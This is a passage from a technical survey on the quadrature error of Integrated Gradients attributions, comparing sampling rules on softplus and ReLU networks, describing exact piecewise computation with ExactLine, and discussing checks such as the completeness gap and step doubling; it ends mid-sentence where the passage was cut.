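*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same path integral as Integrated Gradients to divide an indicator for a whole population among its individual agents. The paper tested the $1/n^2$ rate on an indicator whose integral has a formula, so the exact attributions were known. With 10,000 agents, the midpoint rule's absolute errors, summed over the agents and taken relative to the exact attributions, were 0.004 with 5 points, 0.001 with 10, 0.00025 with 20 and 0.0000011 with 300. The error fell by a factor of about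 3600 between 5 and 300 points, as the $1/n^2$ rate predicts ($60^2=3600$). Because the test compares individual attributions, errors of opposite sign could not cancel as they can in a completeness gap.

The midpoint rule adds no computation on a straight path. For this reason, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies a variant of Integrated Gradients to the connections inside a language model, replaces the original implementation's sample points $i/T$ with $(i-0.5)/T$. On a curved path generated by another model, the midpoint rule also needs intermediate states of the path, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* points out, but the number of gradients stays the same.

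*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) compared sampling rules on Gaussian process regression, where a formula gives the exact attributions. This kind of model predicts a value as a weighted sum of smooth functions, each centred on a training example. The model predicted wine quality from 11 physical and chemical measurements, and the baseline was an average of wines of middling quality. Both the trapezoidal rule and a rule labelled Simpson's came much closer to the exact attributions than the right sum. But the formula printed for the rule labelled Simpson's weights the left end, middle and right end of each interval by $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, which is the trapezoidal rule with twice as many steps. Simpson's actual weights are $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac16$, and they reduce the error to order $1/n^4$. If the experiment used the printed weights, both results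 support the trapezoidal rule, and Simpson's rule was not tested.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which Feng and colleagues use for their polynomial network, is exact with $n$ points for every polynomial up to degree $2n-1$. Softplus networks are not polynomial, but their gradients are analytic on the path, so a power series describes them near every point. For such functions, each additional quadrature point eventually divides the error by a roughly constant factor, so the error shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$. This factor depends on how far the function extends smoothly into complex values of $\alpha$.

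### One softplus unit in numbers

A single unit is enough to compare all these estimates. Take $F(z) = s_\beta(z-0.33)$ with baseline 0, input 1 and $n=10$. The displacement is 1, and the path gradient is

$$g(\alpha) = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha-0.33)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

an S-shaped curve that passes one half at $\alpha=0.33$. With $\beta=5$ the rise stretches over most of the path. With $\beta=50$ nearly all of it falls between about 0.25 and 0.41, less than two steps. ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.33. The exact attribution is $F(1)-F(0)$, so every error can be worked out exactly.

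| | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=50$ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribution | 0.6418 | 0.6700 | 0.6700 |
| Right sum | 0.6816 | 0.7154 | 0.7000 |
| **Error of the right sum** | +0.0398 | +0.0454 | +0.0300 |
| Leading term, $(g(1)-g(0))/(2n)$ | 0.0402 | 0.0500 | does not apply |
| Variation bound, $V/n$ | 0.0805 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Maximum-curvature bound, $\beta/(8n)$ | 0.0625 | 0.6250 | none |
| **Error of the trapezoidal rule** | −0.0004 | −0.0046 | −0.0200 |
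| **Error of the midpoint rule** | +0.0002 | +0.0047 | +0.0300 |
| **Error of Gauss–Legendre, 10 points** | below $10^{-9}$ | −0.0116 | −0.0222 |

Between $\beta=5$ and $\beta=50$, the curvature bound grows tenfold, but the right sum's error grows by only 14%. ReLU has no finite curvature bound, but its right sum is the most accurate of the three. This is partly luck, because the error depends on where the jump falls between two sample points. The variation bound is at most about 3.5 times the actual error.

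The trapezoidal rule's error depends much more strongly on smoothness. It is about 11 times larger at $\beta=50$ than at $\beta=5$, and more than four times larger again for ReLU. The worst-case bound still overstates this growth. The largest value of $|g''|$ is $\beta^2/(6\sqrt3)$, so the trapezoidal bound grows a hundredfold between $\beta=5$ and $\beta=50$, from 0.002 to 0.2.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature depends most on smoothness. Five points reduce the error to 0.000014 at $\beta=5$, but at $\beta=50$ even ten points give a larger error than the plain trapezoidal rule. The function $g$ has singularities at the complex positions $0.33\pm i\pi/\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ moves them closer to the path. Each additional point eventually divides the error by about 8.5 at $\beta=5$, but only by about 1.3 at $\beta=50$.

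We can measure how many steps smoothing saves by comparing the number needed for an absolute error of at most 0.001. Each count below is the smallest number of steps at which the error is within this tolerance and stays there as more steps are added.

| Rule | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right sum, according to the curvature bound | 625 | 6,250 |
| Right sum, actual | 403 | 500 |
| Trapezoidal | 7 | 14 |
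| Midpoint | 5 | 14 |
| Gauss–Legendre (points) | 4 | about 20 |

With a right sum, the smoother unit needs about four fifths as many steps as the sharp unit. With the other three rules it needs between a fifth and a half as many, while the curvature bound implies a tenth. Changing the rule matters far more than changing the unit. Switching from a right sum to the midpoint rule reduces the sharp unit's step count from 500 to 14, while keeping the right sum and smoothing the unit reduces it to 403.

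The sharp unit needs few trapezoidal steps because its gradient is almost flat at both ends of the path. Once the steps are short enough to follow the gradient's rise, very little error remains. With 20 steps, the trapezoidal error is about 0.00006 at $\beta=50$ and 0.00011 at $\beta=5$, so the sharper unit is now more accurate. The smoother unit's gradient is still changing at the baseline, so $g'(1)-g'(0)$ is not negligible and the error remains of order $1/n^2$.

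A right sum benefits from smoothness in the same way as a trapezoidal sum when the gradient has the same value at baseline and input, because the two sums are then identical. The difference of two units, $s_\beta(z-0.33)-s_\beta(z-0.66)$, comes close to this because its output rises and then levels off, so its gradient rises and then falls back. With ten steps, the right sum's error is −0.0073 at $\beta=50$ and −0.0011 at $\beta=5$. Smoothing divides the error by almost seven, compared with a 12% reduction for the single unit. Any output that is flat near the baseline and saturated near the input has a gradient of this shape.

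Unlike the single-unit case, a deep network has many units that switch at different points along the path, and the gradient can rise and fall repeatedly. Its total variation can then be far larger than the difference between its values at the two ends, and the leading error term becomes reliable only when the steps are short enough to follow every change.

### The softplus theorem

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee prove a theorem on Integrated Hessians that gives a number of points of order $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$ for the one-layer network $F(x)=s_\beta(w\cdot x)$. For the error of one feature in Integrated Gradients, the proof gives $d\beta/\varepsilon$. Both results suggest that a network one-tenth as sharp needs at most a tenth as many points, but the growth with $\beta$ comes from an unnecessary step in the proof.

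The proof starts from the fact that the path gradient is monotone. Along a straight path $w\cdot x$ changes at a constant rate, and $g_i = w_i\,\sigma(\beta w\cdot x)$ therefore only rises or only falls. If it rises, the left sum uses the lowest value in every interval and the right sum the highest, so the integral lies between them. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same observation to show that monotone functions are integrable. The error of either sum can't exceed the difference between the two, and that difference is easy to compute because all the inner sample points cancel:

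$$|\text{error}_i| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\,|g_i(1)-g_i(0)|}{n}.$$

The printed version has the full path length $\|\Delta\|$ in place of $|\Delta_i|$, which is valid but looser for a single feature.

At this point the argument could stop. The function $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1, so $g_i$ stays between 0 and $w_i$ and its net change never exceeds $|w_i|$. Hence

$$n \ge \frac{|\Delta_i|\,|w_i|}{\varepsilon}$$

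is enough for every $\beta$, and for ReLU too. Janizek and colleagues instead apply the mean-value theorem, which turns the net change into a derivative at some point of the path times the displacement. They then replace that derivative with its largest possible value, which is proportional to $\beta/4$, and add up the contributions of $d$ features. This brings in both $d$ and $\beta$. For the unit in the table with $\beta=50$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the derivative version asks for 12,500 steps, the net-change version for 1,000, and the actual number is 500.

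The derivative version is better when $\beta$ is small. The net change of $g_i$ is at most $\beta|w_i|\,|w\cdot\Delta|/4$, which is less than $|w_i|$ when $\beta|w\cdot\Delta|$ is less than 4. The unit is then too smooth for its gradient to finish rising between baseline and input, and a right sum needs fewer steps. In the worked example, setting $\beta=1$ reduces the ten-step error from 0.045 to 0.012. But it also changes the exact attribution from 0.67 to 0.54, which is about four times the reduction in error.

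The proof for Integrated Hessians applies the same argument to the second derivative $\beta w_iw_j\,\sigma'(\beta w\cdot x)$, which peaks where $w\cdot x=0$. With an all-zero baseline, the path starts at this peak and the second derivative shrinks steadily along it, so the integral again lies between the left and right sums. The mean-value theorem now introduces a third derivative, whose largest value is proportional to $\beta^2/(6\sqrt3)$. One inequality contains the factor $(2k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the number of points in each direction. This factor approaches 2 as $k$ grows, so the inequality as printed does not show that the error vanishes. For a double sum over $k\times k$ points, the factor should be $(2k-1)/k^2$, which restores the stated rate.

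The $\beta^2$ is also avoidable. The net change of the second derivative is at most $\beta|w_iw_j|/4$, so leaving out the mean-value step gives growth with $\beta$ rather than $\beta^2$. In addition, the definition of Integrated Hessians multiplies the second derivative by $u$, the product of the two integration variables, and the proof omits this factor. With $c=w\cdot x$ and $v=\beta cu$, the part of the integrand that depends on $\beta$ is

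$$u\,\beta\,\sigma'(\beta c u) = \frac{v\,\sigma'(v)}{c},$$

which never exceeds about $0.224/|c|$ in size, however large $\beta$ becomes. It rises once and falls once, so its total variation has a limit that does not depend on $\beta$. Applying the variation bound in each direction then gives a sufficient number of points that does not grow with $\beta$ either. For one layer and a zero baseline, neither method needs ever more points as softplus approaches ReLU.

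### The experiment on deeper networks

Janizek and colleagues also tested whether smoothing helps in networks with more than one layer. They used two untrained networks with random weights, one with 5 hidden layers and one with 10, with 50 units in each layer. They drew 10 inputs of 100 features each from a standard normal distribution and computed Integrated Hessians with an all-zero baseline. They kept the weights fixed and changed only $\beta$.

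They measured error as the difference between the sum of all the pairwise attributions and the change in output, divided by the size of the output. When $\beta$ was lower, the average error over the 10 inputs fell faster as the number of points increased. The effect was stronger in the network with 10 hidden layers.

This is evidence that smoothing can speed up convergence in deep networks, where the one-layer argument about monotone gradients no longer applies. But the experiment measured only Integrated Hessians, which integrates second derivatives. These grow with $\beta$ wherever a unit switches, while the first derivatives used by Integrated Gradients do not. The error measure also sums 10,000 pairwise attributions per input, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. And units may switch in a different pattern along the path with random weights than with trained ones. Measuring how much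 smoothing helps Integrated Gradients would require repeating the comparison on trained networks and reporting the error for each feature under both a right sum and a midpoint rule.

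## What happens in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps?

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear along any straight line, so the path gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps where the pieces meet. Because the Hessian is zero within each piece and undefined at the jumps, the total-variation bound replaces the curvature bound. The total variation of the path gradient is the sum of the sizes of its jumps.

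### Where the jumps come from

On a straight path, the value that enters a first-layer unit (its pre-activation) is a linear function of $\alpha$. It changes sign at most once, so the unit switches on or off at most once. Between switches, every first-layer output is linear in $\alpha$, and so is every second-layer pre-activation. The same argument then applies on each piece to the second layer and every later one.

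A layer with $N_\ell$ ReLU units can cut each incoming piece into at most $N_\ell+1$ parts, so a network with $L$ hidden layers has at most $\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}(N_\ell+1)$ pieces on a line, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation*. For three layers of 100 units, this bound is about a million. Networks have far fewer pieces in practice, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average number grows roughly in proportion to the number of units.

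When unit $j$, with pre-activation $a_j$, switches on, the path gradient of feature $i$ jumps by

$$J_i = c_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $c_j$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the output of the unit. A unit with little influence on the output causes only a small jump, so the number of pieces alone says little about the error.

### What one jump does to a sum

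For a staircase the quadrature error has an exact formula. Suppose the path gradient of a feature jumps by $J$ at a distance $r$ after one of the points $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots$ and before the next. Before multiplication by $\Delta_i$, the jump contributes the following error:

| Rule | Error from the jump | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $J(r-\frac1n)$ | $\lvert J\rvert/n$ |
| Right | $Jr$ | $\lvert J\rvert/n$ |
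| Trapezoidal | $J(r-\frac1{2n})$ | $\lvert J\rvert/(2n)$ |
| Midpoint | $Jr$ if $r<\frac1{2n}$, otherwise $J(r-\frac1n)$ | $\lvert J\rvert/(2n)$ |

The total error is the sum of the contributions from all the jumps. For a fixed staircase, the trapezoidal and midpoint rules therefore lose their $1/n^2$ rate, and their worst-case error is half that of a one-sided sum.

The typical case is more favourable. If the jumps fall at unrelated positions, $r$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and $1/n$. The average error of a right sum is then half of each jump divided by $n$, which adds up to the familiar $(g_i(1)-g_i(0))/(2n)$. The trapezoidal and midpoint rules remove this part. All four rules keep a random part with standard deviation

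$$\frac1n\sqrt{\frac{\sum J^2}{12}} .$$

The trapezoidal rule has a typical error of about $0.29/n$ for a single jump of size 1 and about $0.029/n$ for a hundred jumps of size 0.01, although the total variation is 1 in both cases. Many small jumps therefore behave much like a smooth gradient until the steps are short enough to separate them.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, extend a theorem about smooth models to ReLU networks. In the analysis, they smooth the network by averaging its output over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ in the input. This gives the gradient a finite Lipschitz constant, but one of order $1/\sigma$, so the curvature bound grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, as it does when softplus approaches ReLU.

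### One gradient per piece

If the positions of the jumps are known, no approximation is necessary. Sotoudeh and Thakur find them with a procedure they call ExactLine:

1. Start with the whole path as a single piece.
2. For each ReLU layer, compute every unit's pre-activation at both ends of each piece. If the two values $q$ and $r$ have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the piece. Cut the piece there.
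3. After the last layer, compute the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiply it by the displacement across that piece, and add up the results.

Fully connected layers, convolutions and batch normalisation with fixed statistics map straight lines to straight lines, so they need no cuts. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry in each window, needs a cut wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

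Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the cuts with a toy loan model that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and outputs an approval score and a premium:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age} + \text{income} + 3), \qquad \text{premium} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income} + 3).$$

The path runs from age 20 and income 30 to age 30 and income 50. The score's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at $\alpha=1/3$. The premium's falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at $\alpha=2/3$. These two cuts give three pieces:

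| Part of the path | Gradient of the score (age, income) | Gradient of the premium (age, income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (0, 0) | (2, −1.3) |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | (−1.7, 1) | (2, −1.3) |
| 2/3 to 1 | (−1.7, 1) | (0, 0) |

The score's gradient is nonzero on two thirds of the path. Age therefore receives $10\times(-1.7)\times\frac23\approx-11.33$ and income $20\times1\times\frac23\approx13.33$. The two attributions sum to 2, the increase in the score.

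Another layer can add more cuts. Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{score}-\text{premium})$. The difference is −2 at $\alpha=1/3$ and 1 at $\alpha=2/3$, so the new unit switches on two thirds of the way through the middle piece, at $\alpha=5/9$. The output's gradient is zero before that point, $(-3.7, 2.3)$ from there to $2/3$, and $(-1.7, 1)$ on the last third. Adding up the pieces gives attributions of −9.78 for age and 11.78 for income, which again sum to 2.

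Merging pieces of the path because the output is straight across them can give wrong attributions. Take $F(z_1,z_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-\frac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2-\frac12)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output is zero along the whole path, but the gradient jumps from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ halfway. The exact attributions are $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, which neither gradient alone gives. Sotoudeh and Thakur distinguish a straight output from a constant gradient, and prove that their cuts for ReLU layers keep the whole gradient constant on each piece. Qi and colleagues use nearly the same layer-by-layer procedure but define the number of pieces by the output, which would give one piece in this example.

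### What the exact values revealed in 2019

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to measure the error of the usual Riemann sums. They took three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and explained each test image against a black baseline. They first used the recommended number of samples, at which the attributions roughly add up to the change in output. They then increased the number of samples until the attributions came within 5% of the exact ones.

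| | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error at the recommended count | 24.95% | 24.05% | 45.34% |
| Samples for 5% error, left sum | 137 | 150 | 269 |
| Samples for 5% error, right sum | 139 | 148 | 278 |
| Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | 92 | 92 | 223 |
| Gradients for the exact value | 2,583 | 3,579 | 14,065 |

The errors at the recommended count can be this large because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total, as they did for $z_1^2-z_2^2$.

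The sample counts are averages that leave out cases requiring more than 1,000 samples, so they understate how many samples the hardest images need. Sotoudeh and Thakur also required the error to stay within 5% for up to five further samples, because some counts gave accurate results by luck. In the loan model, for example, the midpoint rule for the score is exact with three steps, but 12.5% too large with four and 10% too small with five.

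The trapezoidal rule reduced the average number of samples by 33%, 39% and 17% in the three networks, far less than its advantage on smooth functions would suggest. This fits the analysis of single jumps, in which the rule removes the systematic part of the error but not the random part. In each network, the rule was less accurate than the one-sided sums for some images. It is still the better default, and *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that its findings led the official implementation of Integrated Gradients to adopt it.

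The exact computation took 28 to 63 times as many gradients as the trapezoidal rule needed for 5% error. Locating the pieces took much less time. SyReNN, the successor to ExactLine, processed 100 lines in 20.8, 183.3 and 615.5 seconds for the three networks, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. On large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ExactLine took over an hour because of very large max-pooling layers, and storing the activations at every cut often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

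### Networks with fewer pieces

Training can change the number of linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction. They used two training methods: PGD, which searches for such changes and trains on them, and DiffAI, which trains the network so that its robustness can be proved. For the same change in input, the robust networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces, with larger reductions under DiffAI.

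This would reduce the computation needed for exact attributions, but it doesn't show that a Riemann sum needs fewer steps. The lines in this experiment ran from test images to slightly altered versions of them, not from a black baseline, and the count doesn't measure the size of the jumps. Those jumps can matter even over short distances. Between an image and its adversarial version, the gradient at the image differed from the gradients on the pieces by more than 250% on average.

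The bias-free networks mentioned earlier, which need only one gradient, have no jumps on a path from a zero baseline, because every pre-activation is proportional to $\alpha$ and can't change sign. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, measured how much removing the biases reduces accuracy by training three ImageNet classifiers with and without them. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50.

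In the ordinary versions, the gradient at the input multiplied by the input differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98%. Without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%. Hesse and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to the numerical approximation of the integral. Since the gradient is constant along the path except at the baseline, rounding or a sample taken at the baseline is a more likely cause than step length. Another drawback is that a network without biases always outputs zero for an all-zero input.

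### Softmax adds curvature

Inside a linear region of a ReLU classifier, all the curvature of a class probability comes from the softmax, the smooth nonlinear function that turns logits into probabilities. The gradients of the logits are enough to calculate this curvature. *TASTE* (2026), which detects inputs unlike the training data, uses the softmax's curvature to compute second derivatives of a ReLU classifier.

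Along a path, let $s_j$ be the constant slope of logit $j$ on a piece, $p_j$ the probability of class $j$, and $\bar s=\sum_j p_js_j$ the average slope. Differentiating the softmax twice gives

$$\frac{d^2p_c}{d\alpha^2} = p_c\Big[(s_c-\bar s)^2-\sum_j p_j(s_j-\bar s)^2\Big].$$

A Riemann sum can be much less accurate for a softmax probability than for the difference between logits. Suppose there are two classes, the whole path lies in one linear region of the network, and the difference between the logits rises from −4 to 4. One gradient gives exact attributions for this difference. The probability rises by 0.964, but a single gradient at the midpoint gives attributions that add up to 2.

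ExactLine's guarantee applies to logits but not to probabilities, because Sotoudeh and Thakur's theorem covers only networks whose nonlinearities are all ReLU, even though they define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1. With two classes, the probability on each piece depends on a single linear function of the input, so the attributions can be computed exactly by applying the proportional split for a single unit, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also uses, to each piece. With more classes, an exact calculation needs the gradient of every logit on each piece, plus integrals of products of probabilities, which require no further gradients.

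The training loss curves for the same reason. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the Hessian

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits. They prove that, with many classes and a probability near 1 for the predicted class, this matrix has approximately one nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. A small step inside a linear region then changes the length of the loss gradient but hardly its direction. The result says little about the low-confidence stretch of a path near the baseline.

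The formula also explains why *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* found that penalising the size of the gradient as well as the curvature of the logits reduces the curvature of the loss more efficiently. In a ReLU network, the logits have no curvature inside a region, and the remaining curvature of the loss grows with the square of the logits' gradients.

### Which networks the exact method still covers

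Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in 2021 that nearly all the leading image-recognition models supplied with the machine-learning library PyTorch were piecewise linear. In 2026, Myana and colleagues described smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Of the six image models in their main experiments, only ResNet101 is piecewise linear. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use the smooth activation GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, which is also smooth, and MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

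A transformer would not be piecewise linear even with ReLU activations. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and the product of two linear functions of $\alpha$ is quadratic. The attention weights also usually pass through a softmax, and layer normalisation divides by a statistic of the current input. Sotoudeh and Thakur planned linear over-approximations for smooth activations such as tanh, but using these would give up exactness.

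ReLU networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later output, are still piecewise linear because a sum of linear functions is linear. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives an algorithm for such networks that returns the region of input space corresponding to any choice of active and inactive units. Finding every region this way means trying every combination of units, but attribution requires only the regions that the path crosses.

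Other recent work uses the linear pieces for purposes besides attribution. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several algorithms that enumerate the regions, and *Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (2026) integrates over the regions to solve differential equations. None of these methods extends exact Integrated Gradients to transformers.

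The exact method also goes unused where it would be easy. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains a small classifier with one hidden ReLU layer and approximates Integrated Gradients with a Riemann sum. For the logit of such a network there is an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i\sum_j c_j\,w_{ji}\,t_j,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $c_j$ is the weight from that unit to the logit, and $t_j$ is the fraction of the path on which the unit is active. The pre-activations at the baseline and the input determine every $t_j$, so the calculation needs no sampling along the path.

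## How can a user tell whether enough steps were taken?

The usual check, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017, is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. It takes almost no computation and can reveal that a sum used too few steps, but it can't confirm that the number was sufficient. To test that, a user has to compare the attributions of individual features across step counts or sampling rules, though these attributions sometimes match and are still wrong.

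### What the completeness gap measures

Let $e_i$ be the error of feature $i$, its computed attribution minus its exact one. The exact attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so

$$\text{gap} = \Big|\sum_i \text{computed}_i - \big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\Big| = \Big|\sum_i e_i\Big|.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a continuously differentiable $F$, this gap equals the absolute quadrature error in integrating the output's slope along the path, $\sum_i\Delta_i\,g_i(\alpha)$. Every feature uses the same sample points, so the features' Riemann sums add up to the Riemann sum of the slope. The exact integral of the slope is the change in output. The difference between this Riemann sum and the exact integral is the quadrature error of the total, and its absolute value is the gap.

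The proof uses a right Riemann sum, but the argument works for any rule that applies the same points and weights to every feature. It also works for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at creases, as long as the path crosses the creases and does not run along one.

The gap is the absolute value of the summed feature errors, which is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that the absolute errors total at least 0.1. But a small gap doesn't guarantee small errors, because positive and negative errors can cancel. For $z_1^2-z_2^2$, the gap is zero at every step count although both attributions are wrong.

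With many features, the difference can be very large. Suppose each of the 150,528 values of a colour image has an error of the same size $e$ and a random, independent sign. The absolute errors add up to $150{,}528\,e$, but the gap is typically only around $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,e$, or $388\,e$. Errors in real networks are not independent, so this is only an illustration. But cancellation does matter in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured mean errors of 24 to 45% even at step counts chosen by this test.

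Relying on the gap is harmless in the polynomial network of Feng and colleagues because its degree is bounded, unlike an ordinary network's, and that bound already makes each individual attribution exact. In their four-block experiment, the gap fell to the rounding limit of 32-bit arithmetic at eight Gauss–Legendre points, as the theory predicts.

### Judging the size of a gap

A fixed limit on the gap can be too lenient when the output hardly changes. *XU-RS* explains the width of the probability interval that a classifier built on a language model gives to an answer. Widths lie between 0 and 1, and the initial limits on the gap were a median of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. In one test case, the width differed by only 0.00264 between baseline and input, so attributions of zero for every token would have met both limits. The actual gap was 0.000011, or about 0.4% of the change.

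Dividing the gap by the change in output causes the opposite problem, because when large positive and negative attributions almost cancel, the change is close to zero and a harmless error looks very large. Dividing by the sum of the absolute attributions avoids both problems of scale, but it still doesn't detect errors that cancel each other out.

Averaging over baselines can also make errors cancel. One calculation in *XU-RS* averages Integrated Gradients over 128 reference prompts, and a gap of +0.1 for one prompt could cancel a gap of −0.1 for another. The paper therefore checks the gap for each reference before averaging. With 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five, the mean gap was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025.

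This took 73,216 gradients. Using 2,048 points on every reference would have taken 262,144. *XU-RS* did not run the larger calculation, so we don't know how closely the smaller one matches it. If a user relies on the gap to choose which references get more points, they will miss any reference whose errors happen to cancel.

A tiny gap also doesn't show that the baseline is the one the user intended. To compare two prompts of different lengths, *XU-RS* had to align their tokens and reuse the original prompt's position settings. In one case, adding a medical test result to the prompt lowered the width by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but with the aligned baseline, the width rose by 0.003. The attributions accounted for this rise almost perfectly, and adding steps would not have recovered the 0.479 decrease. A user can detect this problem without computing attributions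 by running the model on the baseline before and after alignment.

### Doubling the number of steps

A more direct test computes every feature's attribution with $n$ steps and again with $2n$, then compares the values. If the error of a right sum is about $C/n$, the two results differ by

$$\frac{C}{n}-\frac{C}{2n}=\frac{C}{2n},$$

which is the error that remains at $2n$. For the midpoint and trapezoidal rules on a smooth gradient, the error falls to a quarter, so the difference is three times the remaining error. In the $z_1^2-z_2^2$ example, a right sum gives the first feature 1.25 with four steps and 1.125 with eight. The difference of 0.125 is exactly the error at eight steps, while the gap is zero both times.

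Going from $n$ to $2n$ steps requires only $n$ new gradients for right and trapezoidal sums, because all the old sample points are used again. The midpoint rule has no sample points in common between $n$ and $2n$ steps, but it can reuse all the old ones when the number of steps triples.

The test fails when both step counts produce the same error. In the loan model from the previous section, the score's gradient is zero for the first third of the path and constant after that, so its exact average is two thirds of its final value. A right sum with four steps has three of its four sample points in the constant part, and one with eight steps has six of eight. Both sums therefore estimate the average as three quarters of the final value, so the two sets of attributions agree even though they are all 12.5% too large.

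The completeness gap reveals this mistake, because the attributions add up to 2.25 and the score rises by only 2. A third step count that is not a multiple of the first also reveals it. With seven steps, five of the seven points fall after the switch, which gives about 0.71. Requiring several neighbouring counts to agree, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did, protects against this kind of chance agreement.

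### Comparing with a much finer sum

A user can compare the attributions with those from a much higher step count, which stand in for the exact answer. *GNN-VIEW* compared 4 steps with 64 for a weather model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, using two forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020 and the climatological mean as the baseline. The 4-step attributions accounted for 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature and 98.8% of the change in predicted precipitation. The attribution maps looked much the same at both step counts, though a few values in the precipitation map were slightly smaller. In the ranking of the ten most important inputs for temperature, two neighbouring inputs swapped places.

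*GNN-VIEW* treats the 64-step result as ground truth because its attributions account for 99.99% of the change in output, but this again tests only their total. A second experiment provides better support. It compared $n$ with $2n$ steps on 50 random forecasts and on the 50 with the largest prediction errors, with a cap on how many came from one group of variables. From 4 steps up, both the maps and the rankings correlated well with those at twice the step count.

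The model's design may explain why so few steps work so well. It copies the previous value of the target variable directly to the output, and one gradient is enough to integrate this linear contribution exactly. If the copied values also receive the largest attributions, they can dominate a correlation and hide errors in the smaller attributions.

### Why stable rankings are not enough

Users often care mainly about which features matter most, so they can check whether the feature ranking stays the same with more computation. *XU-RS* tested this on four synthetic medical questions with Expected Gradients, which samples baselines and path positions at random. The table gives median results, and both the rank correlation and the difference in values compare calculations with different numbers of samples.

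| Baseline | Rank correlation | Difference in values | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.995 | 15.6% | 0.065 |
| Aligned paired prompt | 1.000 | 3.8% | 0.014 |
| Zero embedding | 0.984 | 33.8% | 0.643 |

The zero-embedding baseline has an almost stable ranking, but its gap is nearly two thirds of the scale. The rankings also use only the size of each token's attribution vector, so they contain no information about signs.

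Comparing rankings doesn't reveal an error that multiplies every attribution by the same factor. For a weighted sum of squares with a zero baseline, a right Riemann sum multiplies every attribution by $1+1/n$, so a single step doubles them all without changing their order. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, doesn't reveal such an error either. For $z_1^2-z_2^2$, the correlation between $n$ and $2n$ steps is always 1 and the gap is always 0. A user who checked only the correlation and the gap would accept a single step, even though it doubles the attributions.

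Rank correlations can also be high merely because most attributions are almost zero. *GNN-VIEW* avoided Spearman's rank correlation for this reason in a separate test, where the maps had millions of entries. The overlap between the top 20 features, or the largest change in any important attribution, is more informative.

Scores on a later task are even weaker evidence of the integration error. Feng and colleagues compared exact attributions with ordinary Integrated Gradients on the same polynomial networks. They removed or kept the highest-ranked nodes and measured how much the prediction changed. The two methods gave nearly identical results. This suggests that the approximation was accurate enough to choose those nodes, but not necessarily accurate enough to measure each node's contribution.

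### Comparing two sampling rules

Left and right sums with the same $n$ share all but one of their sample points, so comparing them takes only one extra gradient evaluation. If the gradient only rises or only falls along the path, the error is at most the difference between the two sums, as in the softplus proof. If the gradient rises and then returns to its starting value, the two sums are identical even when both are inaccurate.

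Comparing the midpoint rule with the trapezoidal rule looks like an independent test, but it is the doubling test again. The average of the two is the trapezoidal sum with $2n$ steps:

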